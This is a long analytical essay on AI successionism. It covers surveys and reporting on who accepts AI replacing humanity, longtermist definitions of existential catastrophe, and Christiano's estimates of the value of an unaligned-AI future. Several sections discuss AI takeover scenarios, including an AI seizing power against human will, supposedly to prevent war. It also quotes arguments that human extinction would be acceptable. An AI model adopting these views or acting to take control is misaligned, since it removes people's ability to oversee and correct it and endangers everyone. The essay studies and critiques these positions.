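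One Astral Codex Ten reader complained that art and individuality should be irrelevant, and that judging joyful successors for lacking art is like thinking less of someone who reads genre novels instead of great literature. Another answered that without some preference about where joy comes from, you end up endorsing wireheading, in which a being does nothing but stimulate its own pleasure centres forever.

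The complaint has some merit, because a liking for music and separate selves may well be a human taste. But people choosing what kind of heir to create are entitled to have tastes. A couple may hope for musical grandchildren, so long as they don't neglect a tone-deaf one. Alexander's conditions about consciousness and force don't depend on taste in the same way. If the successors aren't conscious, there is nobody to inherit anything, and any being that can be killed has reason to want a ban on killing.

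Both Page and Musk have hoped to avoid the choice by merging humans with machines. Page predicted a merger at the party, according to The New York Times, and Musk told the court that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aims at "AI-human symbiosis", as Roytburg reports. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He notes that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects merged minds to fall behind pure AI in the same way. Chess may be a misleading guide, though, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. In a merged mind, the human part might choose which goals to pursue, but it is unclear whether it could keep that role in competition with minds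 that had no human part.

Alexander concludes that the heirs he would accept won't appear by default, and that making them would take the same work as making AI systems we could trust to decide humanity's fate. Musk had pledged money for AI safety research in January 2015, six months before the party Tegmark describes. On Alexander's view, Page had just as much reason to fund that research, since he wanted digital minds to be free.

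## How many people hold the view, and why it spreads

Larry Page and Richard Sutton are famous enough that journalists would quote them even if nobody agreed with them, so their opinions don't show how common successionism is. People sometimes cite two figures instead: that roughly 15 per cent of people who use the e/acc label accept human extinction, and that 5 to 10 per cent of people who develop AI would find it acceptable for AI to replace us. Both figures rest on less evidence than you would expect of a percentage.

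### Where the percentages come from

The 15 per cent figure comes from the December 2023 post in which Zvi Mowshowitz accused Verdon of supporting actions that would probably kill everyone, and of thinking that would be good. In defence of Verdon's followers, he added that surveys showed only a small minority of people with the label on their Twitter profiles, "perhaps roughly 15%", endorsed that position.

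He mentioned it in passing, without giving the sample size or the wording. The wording matters because somebody might agree that a universe of thriving machines would be good, but not that we should do things likely to kill everyone in order to get it. If 100 people answered, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 per cent, even with a random sample. People who display a slogan and then answer a poll about it are not a random sample, and some of them were presumably joking, since Verdon says that e/acc spread through irony.

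The 5 to 10 per cent figure has an even weaker basis. An Astral Codex Ten reader used it in a comment on Scott Alexander's essay about Page and Musk, asking another reader if he wasn't angry at the "5-10% of people in AI development" who would accept humanity being supplanted. The commenter gave no source, and the figure isn't in Alexander's essay. The other reader had just been discussing the probability of doom, which people he met at a conference had put at a few per cent. That percentage is easy to confuse with the share of people who would accept being supplanted, but it measures only how likely people think doom is.

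Andrew Critch, who named successionism, at least explained how he reached a similar number. In 2024 he wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seem to be okay with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. He defines a successionist strictly, as someone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it.

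This is better evidence than an unsourced comment, because colleagues may admit things to each other that they would never tell a pollster. But it is still one man's impression. If Critch spoke to 300 people, 1 to 10 per cent would be three to thirty of them, and it is hard to keep an accurate count over years of conversation. People who discuss extinction with a researcher known for worrying about it are also unlikely to be typical of AI developers. Critch also expects 1 to 10 per cent of all humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people, but that is a forecast of how people will behave, separate from his estimate for developers.

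In June 2023, in a discussion of *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, someone asked the psychologist Geoffrey Miller what evidence he had that a sizeable minority would accept human extinction for the sake of building AI. Miller pointed to a few published examples and to the many e/acc people he had met on Twitter. Those examples show that some people hold this view, but not what share of any group they make up.

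### What surveys have asked

No one seems to have asked a representative sample of researchers or of the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, though surveys have asked related questions.

When the group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", half said 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which objects to the framing of the question. These answers can't be used to count successionists, because a researcher who answers 20 per cent might welcome that outcome or dread it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it helped to set off a public panic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people had just discovered that AI researchers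 routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and wanted to know why anyone would race towards a technology that its builders think could destroy us.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years on a scale from bad to good. "Destroys humanity" scored −43.4 per cent, so the average respondent clearly disliked the idea. But "leads to personal loneliness" scored −43.5 per cent and "knows my secrets" −45.7 per cent. Hardly anybody can really think that an AI knowing their secrets is worse than one destroying humanity. Respondents also thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, so perhaps they didn't take the item seriously enough to rate it properly.

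An average can also hide a minority with the opposite view. The result would have been the same if one respondent in ten had rated the destruction of humanity at +50 per cent and the others had averaged about −54 per cent.

People who reject warnings about extinction from AI may still be appalled by the idea of replacement, since the reasons they commonly give don't imply approval of it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 36 per cent of those who disagreed thought other priorities mattered more, climate change in particular, and 23.4 per cent said AI wouldn't cause extinction. The first reason was the most common, and younger people gave it more often (43.3 per cent) than older people (27.8 per cent).

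A useful survey would have to describe particular futures. If it asked only "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity?", the people who said yes might include both someone who could accept humanity choosing to hand over to AI after a thousand years of thought and someone who could accept AI killing everyone next year. The survey would also need a way to identify joke answers, which can badly distort small percentages. When Public Policy Polling asked American voters in 2013 whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, 4 per cent said yes. If 5 per cent of engineers said they would welcome extinction, it would be hard to know how many meant it.

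Long interviews avoid some of these problems because guests have time to explain themselves. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and sort them into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the dangers are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently.

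If many of the guests were successionists, values would probably divide them more often. But speakers left 42.5 per cent of the value premises unstated, and the models had to infer them. A model would probably fill in the usual assumption that extinction is bad, so a guest who privately welcomed it could look like everyone else. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what people said, which may differ from the reasoning that led to their opinions.

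### What reporters heard

In 2025 the author David A. Price wrote a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". He distinguished them from optimists, who thought aligning AI would be no problem, and doomers, who wanted to stop before AI killed everyone. This third group did not see why that would be a big deal. In the excerpts that Slashdot reprinted, Price describes their view as a niche position with some influential believers.

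Price's best source on how many people hold the view is Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works as a researcher at Microsoft but doesn't speak for the company. Lanier had heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes you excessively committed to the human species. He said such sentiments were common at AI researchers' dinners and parties, where some regard favouring people over AI as a "mind virus". But he also said that few people actually believe this, though they hold positions of great influence. The sentiments can be common in conversation even if few people believe them, since people often repeat ideas they would never act on.

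The claim grew as other outlets repeated it. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, summarised Price's essay under a headline that its contents don't support. Sutton and Faggella gave their opinions openly, on the record. Sutton said only that extinction would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back, not that he hoped for it. Landymore does point out that Sutton doesn't run a big technology firm or design its models.

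Faggella invited Sigal Samuel of Vox to his "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. She concluded that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential.

Attending the event doesn't by itself show that someone holds the view. Samuel was there to report, and Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, was there to tell the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella, the organiser, replied that Carson was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella is right, the view is rare elsewhere in the country.

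Those who disagreed with Carson also disagreed with each other. Some were transhumanists, who want some version of humanity to carry on, while others wanted our descendants to leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then take it "off the leash", and that only a select group would make it through. Many at the symposium would not call themselves successionists, and some would count as opponents under a strict definition like Critch's.

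A researcher from one of the major AI companies went furthest, telling Samuel over drinks afterwards that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because companies had trained AI on human writing and so the human spirit would live on. The same reasoning implies that losing everyone in Lisbon would be little cause for regret if the city's books survived. His remark is good evidence that at least one person helping to build advanced AI holds the view. But only about two dozen people were at the drinks, and even if all of them had worked at AI companies and agreed with him, they would have made up about half a percent of a workforce of 5,000.

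Samuel's evidence about powerful people is similarly mixed. Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", Garry Tan invested in Verdon's company, and Sam Altman told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". All three showed enthusiasm for speed, though Altman may have been teasing, and none of these actions commits them to accepting human extinction.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, figures in this debate mostly because he hesitated when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him, in a June 2025 interview, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. The pause was long enough that Douthat remarked on it, and Thiel said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, then talked about transhumanism and his wish for people to change themselves far more radically than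 they do now.

Many people took Thiel's pause as an admission that he wants humanity replaced. It fits at least as well with uncertainty about whether people with transformed bodies and minds would still be the human race, which philosophers are also unsure about. Thiel has hoped for years to defeat ageing and would like to live indefinitely, so he seems unlikely to support a movement that wants to replace humans, including him.

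### Why it might appeal to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit asks why successionism might catch on, leaving aside whether it is true. He starts from predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will experience and tries to reduce its errors. People feel discomfort when their own beliefs conflict, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. People are also always recombining ideas and passing them on. If many of them feel the same discomfort, an idea that relieves it has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it is true.

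Kulveit thinks people who work on advanced AI have a lot of discomfort to relieve. Most of them know the argument that humans may not stay in control of minds far more powerful than their own, yet they are speeding up the arrival of such minds. Like nearly everyone, they think of themselves as good people. They may also be sad that their own talents will soon be obsolete, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Several centuries of progress have taught them to expect technology to turn out well. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, engineers who might be helping to end the human race can see themselves as helping to bring its successor into the world.

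An engineer who wants to feel better about building AI can more easily decide that the risk is small, or that it is best for responsible people to build the technology first, than accept successionism. Kulveit counts the first two among the popular justifications and successionism as a less common one.

He also thinks the ideology draws on ideas and feelings that were already common, including guilt about what humans have done to the environment and to animals, the picture of AI systems as our children, and the moral prestige of the fight against racism. People who grew up with civil-rights activists as their heroes will not want to hear that they are on the bigots' side, as the word "speciesism" implies.

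AI systems may give the view a new way to spread. Kulveit notes that chatbot personas that claim to be conscious, or that form close bonds with their users, can attract people who will protect and spread them. Companies push the other way because they want products that seem harmless, and they often instruct chatbots to deny being conscious. Kulveit doesn't claim to know which pressure will be stronger.

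He says the dissonance is stronger the closer people are to the creation of human-level AI, both in time and in their social circles. If he is right, successionism should be more common in AI companies than in university statistics departments, and more common now than ten years ago. Lanier's dinner parties fit this prediction, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people who already like the idea of machine minds tend to go into AI. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when there was no commercial race to superintelligence that could have made him feel guilty. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to ask engineers what they think of AI replacing humanity before they join an AI company and again some years later.

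The most substantial objection to Kulveit's essay came from a reader who was probably the AI researcher Richard Ngo, since he mentions having written an essay that closely resembles one of Ngo's. He agreed that such forces are powerful and deserve study, but he thought it bad form to psychologise your opponents before answering their arguments, and he said you could write much the same essay about AI safety.

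That essay would be easy to write. People who fear AI get to be heroes too, as members of a small group that saw a danger everyone else missed. Their fear gives ordinary office work enormous meaning, and some of them earn salaries that depend on it. None of this shows that they are wrong about AI, just as a nervous passenger's need to believe his plane is safe doesn't make the plane unsafe. Kulveit argues separately against successionism in an appendix, but his theory of how it spreads doesn't strengthen those arguments.

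Another reader strongly disagreed with the objection. He said that people in the industry who openly want to replace the human race are a danger to it, and that it is useful to know how people come to hold this view. In what appears to be his own reply, Kulveit conceded part of the objection. He said he had somewhat similar worries about the ideology of doom and had made notes for an essay about it. He doubted that readers would follow the theory without a case study, but accepted that he could have used several.

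Kulveit advises being suspicious of any surprisingly neat way out of the tension about AI, especially one that makes you the hero. This seems sensible for anyone, including people who believe they are saving the world.

Critch has met successionists whose motives seem to go well beyond relief from guilt. Some thought humanity deserved punishment for the harm it has done. Some cared more about reaching a transhumanist future than about who survived to see it, and others thought of AI systems as humanity's children. He also worries about people who fall in love with an AI and people who care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else. He points out that such people could build the same machines together without discussing why each of them accepts the result. If he is right, making AI obedient would not be enough to protect humanity, because some of the people giving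 the orders would be successionists.

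## What longtermists want to survive

Some of the successionists Andrew Critch met cared more about reaching a transhumanist future than about who would be alive to see it. The best-known longtermists would object to that attitude, but few of them insist that future people be biological humans. Their objections are easy to misread because words such as "humanity" and "human civilisation" can mean quite different things.

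### Three meanings of "humanity"

In its narrowest sense, humanity is a biological species, *Homo sapiens*, which survives as long as some of its members keep having children. Even this sense is slightly unclear. The paper *‘Humanity’* notes that scientists use "human" for every member of the genus *Homo*, which would include the Neanderthals.

Humanity can also mean a civilisation that carries on human values and choices. English has survived since Chaucer in roughly this way, although he would struggle to follow a conversation today. Each generation learned it from the one before, kept most of it and changed some.

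In their broadest sense, "humanity" and "human-originating civilisation" mean any flourishing civilisation that began on Earth, whatever its members are made of and however they came to be in charge. The choice of meaning determines whether humanity counts as surviving in the cases that successionists and longtermists argue about.

| What "humanity" means | Everyone uploads | People choose AI heirs and die out | An AI seizes power |
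|---|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Does not survive | Does not survive | Survives only if the AI keeps some people alive |
| A civilisation that carries on human values and choices | Survives, if the uploads keep both | Survives, if the heirs share the values | Does not survive, because nobody chose the AI |
| Any flourishing civilisation that began on Earth | Survives, if the uploads flourish | Survives, if the heirs flourish | Survives, if the AI's civilisation flourishes |

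Survival of the species is a poor measure of a good future. If an AI took over the world and kept 10,000 people in a fenced reserve, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but hardly anyone would consider that a good outcome for humanity. If everyone happily moved into computers, the species would be extinct, even though people would still be writing, arguing and falling in love.

Preserving human values is also different from letting people choose their future. Suppose people debate for a century and vote to hand the world to AI heirs, who turn out to care about nothing the voters cared about. People chose that future, but it doesn't carry on their values. Or suppose an AI that shares our values sees that we are about to start a nuclear war and takes control to stop us. Our values would carry on, but against our will. Longtermists who want both human values and human choice to survive have to say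 which they would give up if they could have only one.

### Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life"

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This became the field's central definition. He thought that even a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be horrible but not an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover.

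Bostrom later changed the wording. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his 2012 version, which refers to the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or to the destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". He deliberately left *Homo sapiens* out of both versions. He argued that we have no reason to expect the boundaries of a biological species to match the boundaries of what we value. He wrote that it need not be a catastrophe in any sense if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have children with people like us.

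An AI that killed everybody would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life would not be extinct as long as the AI kept going. Killing eight billion people would still be an atrocity, but under Bostrom's 2012 definition it would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed the potential for desirable development. The classification therefore depends on what counts as "desirable". A successionist could accept the definition unaltered and say that a galaxy full of brilliant machines is exactly the desirable development Bostrom had in mind.

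Bostrom would presumably reply that most such galaxies would not be desirable at all. But that depends on what the machines would be like and what is worth having, and his definition doesn't specify either.

### Ord's "humanity's longterm potential"

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses plainer language, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A reader could easily take this to mean the potential of human beings.

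As Convergence Analysis points out, Ord says he doesn't think only humans count. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and so can look at the world and decide to do what is best. If we ever give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he says, his word "humanity" should include them.

A *moral agent* is a being that can act on moral reasons. A newborn baby is not yet a moral agent, but she is a moral patient, meaning that she can be wronged. In his note, Ord requires our successors to be moral agents, a condition that successionists often leave out. A machine might have pleasures far greater than ours and never wonder whether it was treating anyone fairly. Someone who wanted only more sentience would be pleased with it, but the world would have lost what Ord calls the "upwards force", the capacity to push towards what is just.

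Ord's note also doesn't specify how the new moral agents have to come to power. An AI that responds to moral argument might become convinced that people govern badly and take over without killing anyone. Under the note's wording, it would still belong to "humanity", because it would be a moral agent that we gave rise to. Ord could answer that a being that really responded to moral reasons would not seize power. That answer is convincing if the AI would have to murder people to do it, but less so if the AI thinks it is preventing a war.

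Convergence Analysis also considers dropping humanity from the definition and referring instead to the potential for value in the universe. It decides against this because moral agents might arise without us. Another intelligent species could evolve on Earth after we die out or leave, and there may be aliens. It prefers to read Ord as referring to the potential of "humanity (or its 'descendants')", which excludes a civilisation founded by, for example, an intelligent species descended from raccoons. Convergence Analysis accepts that, on this reading, an existential catastrophe might in theory turn out not to be very bad, if such a civilisation went well.

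### Why a takeover differs from extinction

William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people are wrong to group AI takeover with other extinction risks. Some takeovers would leave humans alive. A pandemic that killed everyone would also end civilisation unless another species rebuilt it, whereas AI agents that took over would probably carry on a civilisation of their own, perhaps for billions of years. He left open how good or bad that civilisation would be.

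He therefore discussed takeover mainly as a form of value lock-in, a point after which the values that guide the world stop changing. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson's review of the book, quotes his reasoning that software can copy itself exactly and doesn't age, so an AI system with fixed goals could in principle enforce them for as long as civilisation lasts. Hanson objected that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values change all the time, and that software tends to rot even though it is immortal.

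MacAskill went further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), questioning how much even ordinary extinction would change. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at about 50 per cent.

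If there is an even chance that another species would build a civilisation in our place, and an even chance that aliens would if no other species did, then out of 100 cases of human extinction, another species replaces us in 50, aliens replace us in 25, and our part of the universe stays empty in the other 25. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then raise the chance of any civilisation existing here by only a quarter of a point. Somebody who thinks all civilisations are equally good, on average, should value preventing extinction about a quarter as much as they might have supposed.

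These figures are guesses, as MacAskill acknowledges. Earth has produced only one species that builds telescopes in about four billion years, which is little evidence to go on. But the argument needs only some chance of replacement, and that chance is much higher in an AI takeover because the AI that would replace us already exists by then.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that civilisation disappears in most existential catastrophes but would continue under AI control after an AI takeover. The essay uses this point against longtermists who defend delay by citing Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which argues that securing a vast future matters far more than reaching it quickly.

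MacAskill accepts that someone who thinks any civilisation is better than none, but that we can't predict or influence how good a civilisation will be, has no longtermist reason to prevent an AI takeover. They would still have the ordinary reason that it might kill them and everyone they know. To call a takeover bad for the long-term future, you have to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than the one humans would have built.

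He suspects that most of his readers do make this judgment. His essay is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which groups misaligned takeover with extinction among the futures worth roughly nothing. Some longtermists defend that low estimate by arguing that value is fragile, so a small mistake about what matters could ruin everything. Whether or not they are right, they are making a judgment about quality, as Page was when he said that digital life would almost certainly turn out well.

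### Human control is not enough either

Longtermists who compare human and AI civilisations by quality must also compare human civilisations with each other. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think we can judge an AI-run future against a human-run one but can't judge a century dominated by the United States against one dominated by China. He thinks human-directed futures, even equally imaginable ones, probably differ dramatically in value, though a longtermist might answer that they resemble each other far more than they resemble AI futures.

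He gives the example of Joseph Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him very closely. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might never have ended. Unlike the decade of tyranny Bostrom describes, this one would have no recovery, so Bostrom's definition should count it as an existential catastrophe. But it would not be a machine takeover, because every decision would reflect the values of one human being.

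So for a longtermist, it can't be enough that a future carries on *some* human's values. An uploaded Stalin would carry on a human's values perfectly, but a community of kind AI systems with no human ancestors would plainly be better.

A longtermist who simply minimised the risk of extinction could choose a future with a lower expected value. For example, a strong world government might cut that risk from 1 per cent to zero, but be authoritarian for ever and make the whole future 5 per cent less good. If a good future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, keeping today's arrangements has an expected value of 0.99, while the world government has a value of 0.95.

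MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as expected variance) about how good the future will be. He thinks most of that third depends on things like who holds power and what kinds of beings people design, rather than on human extinction or AI disempowering us. If he is right, humanity could avoid an AI takeover and still lose most of what longtermists hope for.

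### Which successors, and how

None of these authors defends biology for its own sake, and neither do the people most alarmed about AI. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question of why they don't care about the values of any entities other than humans. They say that humanity should build superintelligence one day, and they endorse the idea of new minds that surpass us. But they call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and they think that rushing ahead now would not produce a wonderful future anyway.

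The longtermists' disagreement with Richard Sutton or Daniel Faggella is therefore narrower than it looks, but important. It concerns which minds succeed us, how the succession happens and what those minds care about. Faggella also says that some successors would be unworthy. The longtermists think that hurrying would probably produce unworthy ones, and that a succession should not begin with killing people.

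MacAskill favors what he calls the long reflection, a stable period in which people are safe from disaster and can work out what a good life and a flourishing society would be. In passages Hanson quotes, MacAskill says it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as fixing our values or spreading across the stars. The long reflection resembles Jan Kulveit's proposal to leave the decision to a wiser humanity.

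Hanson thinks a long reflection could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent. It needs an authority strong enough to stop any country, company or AI system from racing ahead while the others think, and that authority would be well placed to freeze the world's values itself. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in which we have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson objects that MacAskill doesn't consider the danger from the regulations he favours. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who wants a treaty against superintelligence. It is a reason to limit the authority's powers and term of office, as constitutions do, though nobody has tried to write a constitution that had to work for several centuries.

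MacAskill later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that we are rushing towards a world of humans and trillions of AI beings without any vision of how they should live together. "I am a moral philosopher," he said, and "I have no clue what that good society looks like." He now recommends aiming for what he calls *viatopia*. Wiblin, who interviews him for the organisation, explains this as a good intermediate state from which people could go on to something better, since philosophers' utopias tend to look like dystopias before long.

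MacAskill also thinks people have to decide how much of a will of their own AI systems should have. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, quotes him contrasting a hammer, which will hit a nail or a head as its owner pleases, with an AI that has wholly its own goals and helps only if it is paid or feels like it. MacAskill believes the interesting debate lies between these extremes. The choice matters for succession because an AI that only obeys can't be a moral agent in Ord's sense, so it could never be humanity's heir. It would also obey the next Stalin. An AI with firm principles could refuse to obey him or us.

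### Torres's charge

The philosopher Émile P. Torres thinks this careful talk of successors hides how much the two camps have in common. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres describes a belief, widespread in Silicon Valley, that digital beings will inevitably replace biological ones, and a further belief that they should. Torres mainly criticizes the second belief, and gives Page, Sutton, Faggella and, more surprisingly, Yudkowsky as examples of it.

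Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying in a podcast that he would ultimately accept "sacrificing all of humanity" if that would reliably produce superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, and nothing else would. Yudkowsky added that we don't face this trade-off now. In another interview, he said he worried that the organism replacing us wouldn't be better, not that a better one would replace us. Torres concludes that if someone created a better AI, Yudkowsky would apparently have no problem pressing a button that caused our extinction.

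That goes too far, because it drops the condition that there be no other way. A father who would sell the family home if nothing else could pay for his daughter's operation would not necessarily sell it to get her a nicer hospital room. Still, Torres is entitled to point out that Yudkowsky, who has spent much of his life warning people about human extinction, was willing to give up humanity's survival under that condition.

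Torres, who with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru groups transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, distinguishes several senses of "extinction". *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American that summarises a piece in Salon, lists three of them. In *terminal extinction*, all humans disappear. In *final extinction*, they disappear without leaving successors. In *normative extinction*, they leave successors that lack something important, such as consciousness. According to the article, people in these movements fear only final and normative extinction.

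This is close to the truth about longtermists' definitions, but it can't be right about their feelings, since they don't want their families to die. The New American quotes passages in which Ord warns that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy", and in which Bostrom suggests that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

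These passages give Torres's charge its strongest form. Suppose a woman wants there always to be people much like her, who are born, grow old, and raise children. Under Bostrom's definition, the peaceful disappearance of all such people need not be a catastrophe, but a permanent ban on their disappearance might be. She probably hears "reducing the risk of human extinction" as a promise to protect what she cares about. Yet successionists and many longtermists would be content with a distant future in which no such people exist. They disagree about how to get there, but Torres could say that this disagreement will matter to nobody in ten thousand years, because no humans will be left to remember it.

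### A future people choose

Longtermists can reply that how humanity changes or is replaced matters a great deal to the people living through it. A village may stand empty because its young people found work in the city and its old people died in their beds, or because soldiers drove everyone out. Photographs taken a century later might look the same, but it would be absurd to say that the soldiers and the people who moved wanted the same thing. Similarly, a humanity that gradually changes itself, with everyone free to refuse, differs from one that an AI company's product replaces next year.

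This reply shows that the two positions are not equivalent. The difference also matters in practice, since many longtermists want to stop a race that accelerationists want to speed up. But the reply is weaker than it first appears because of who makes the choice.

As with voluntary childlessness, some people would refuse, and *Homo sapiens* would survive for as long as the others respected their refusal. A future that everyone was free to refuse would therefore probably still contain our species, contrary to Torres's charge. So longtermists who rely on free choice ought to promise that people who want to stay biological can do so indefinitely. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions don't require this promise, but keeping it would take very few resources. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so leaving the Sun and its planets to ordinary humans would set aside at most about one hundred-billionth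 of the galaxy's stars.

Like Derek Shiller's ban on force, the promise can't be justified by the total amount of wellbeing alone. It also requires a belief that people have rights. MacAskill leans toward this view in *What We Owe the Future*, where he warns against doing harm for the sake of a better outcome.

The hardest problem is that technology may soon let people manufacture consent. MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AI systems whose preferences somebody designs, and that people might come to choose the preferences of their biological children as well. A dictator in such a world, he argues, would not need secret police, because the population would sincerely support him. They would also sincerely support their own replacement if he designed them to. People might even alter their own preferences. In one of MacAskill's examples, a religious zealot freely chooses to use the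 technology to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could ever change his mind.

The reply to Torres therefore works only if the people who decide formed their views without anyone engineering the answer, and if later generations can reverse at least the early steps. A slow handover under those conditions would not look much like what successionists propose. It might also never be completed, if each generation chose to wait.

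For now, someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to last forever and someone who wants it to become something greater in a thousand years could sign the same treaty against building superintelligence. Torres and Yudkowsky both oppose building it soon. They would disagree over whether to let the treaty lapse, but that question would arise only after their lifetimes.

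## How much a future run by unaligned AI would be worth

MacAskill's argument leaves longtermists to judge how an AI's civilisation would compare with a human one. They can do this on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and a good human-led future, in which advanced AI exists but humans or their chosen heirs are still in control, is worth 1. The *successor value*, written s, is what the future is worth on this scale if AI replaces humans without humans choosing it. Someone who expects lifeless factories to cover the galaxy will put s near 0, and someone who expects a civilisation as good as the human-led one will put it near 1. It is above 1 if the machines would do better than us, and below 0 if their galaxy would be full of suffering.

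Nobody can measure s, and the people who have estimated it admit that they are guessing. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers.

### Christiano's warning about sympathy

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, said that if forced to guess, he would expect an unaligned AI pursuing its own goals to recover about 25 per cent of the value we lose by failing to align it. This puts s at about 0.25. He added that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent.

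Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys you apples because it wrongly believes you like them is aligned but mistaken. An unaligned AI might still have excellent goals of its own, as a stranger might.

Many people feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. They agree that turning the universe into paperclips would be a waste, but they doubt a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano suspects they are comparing AI to children, and he thinks companies are an equally good comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy maximising something that resembles profit. He allows that this could have value, but he thinks that is far from obvious and that neither comparison can settle the question.

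Like Ord, Christiano doesn't think it is enough for a successor to be a moral patient. He thinks an AI's goals matter far more for the long-run future than its experiences, because the goals would determine what happens to everything else.

Christiano worries that compassionate people will slide from caring about an AI's welfare to accepting whatever it decides. Companies can design AI systems to win sympathy, so a PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than people do, and anyone who objected to its plans would look like a monster. He accepts that people could also make the opposite mistake, since humans have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better. He wants people to study the nature of the minds they build instead of taking sides for or against AI in general.

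### When handing over could be good

Christiano would call an AI a good successor only if he preferred giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. On the scale above, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs an s above 0.9.

Some people in Christiano's field thought that no unaligned AI could reach this bar, but he disagreed, partly because of the golden rule. He would feel uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri for their own benefit, much as he would if one country did it to another. If we can't align AI, our position may resemble meeting aliens when we have all the power because we got here first. We could use that power to keep them out, but if that seriously risked extinction, a good cosmic citizen might let them in.

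He then describes a strange way of building an AI. Engineers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. These people would live inside computers and think much faster than we do, so Christiano expects them to survive ecological disasters and to have an easier time aligning any AI they built. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks this exchange would be better for everybody than a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

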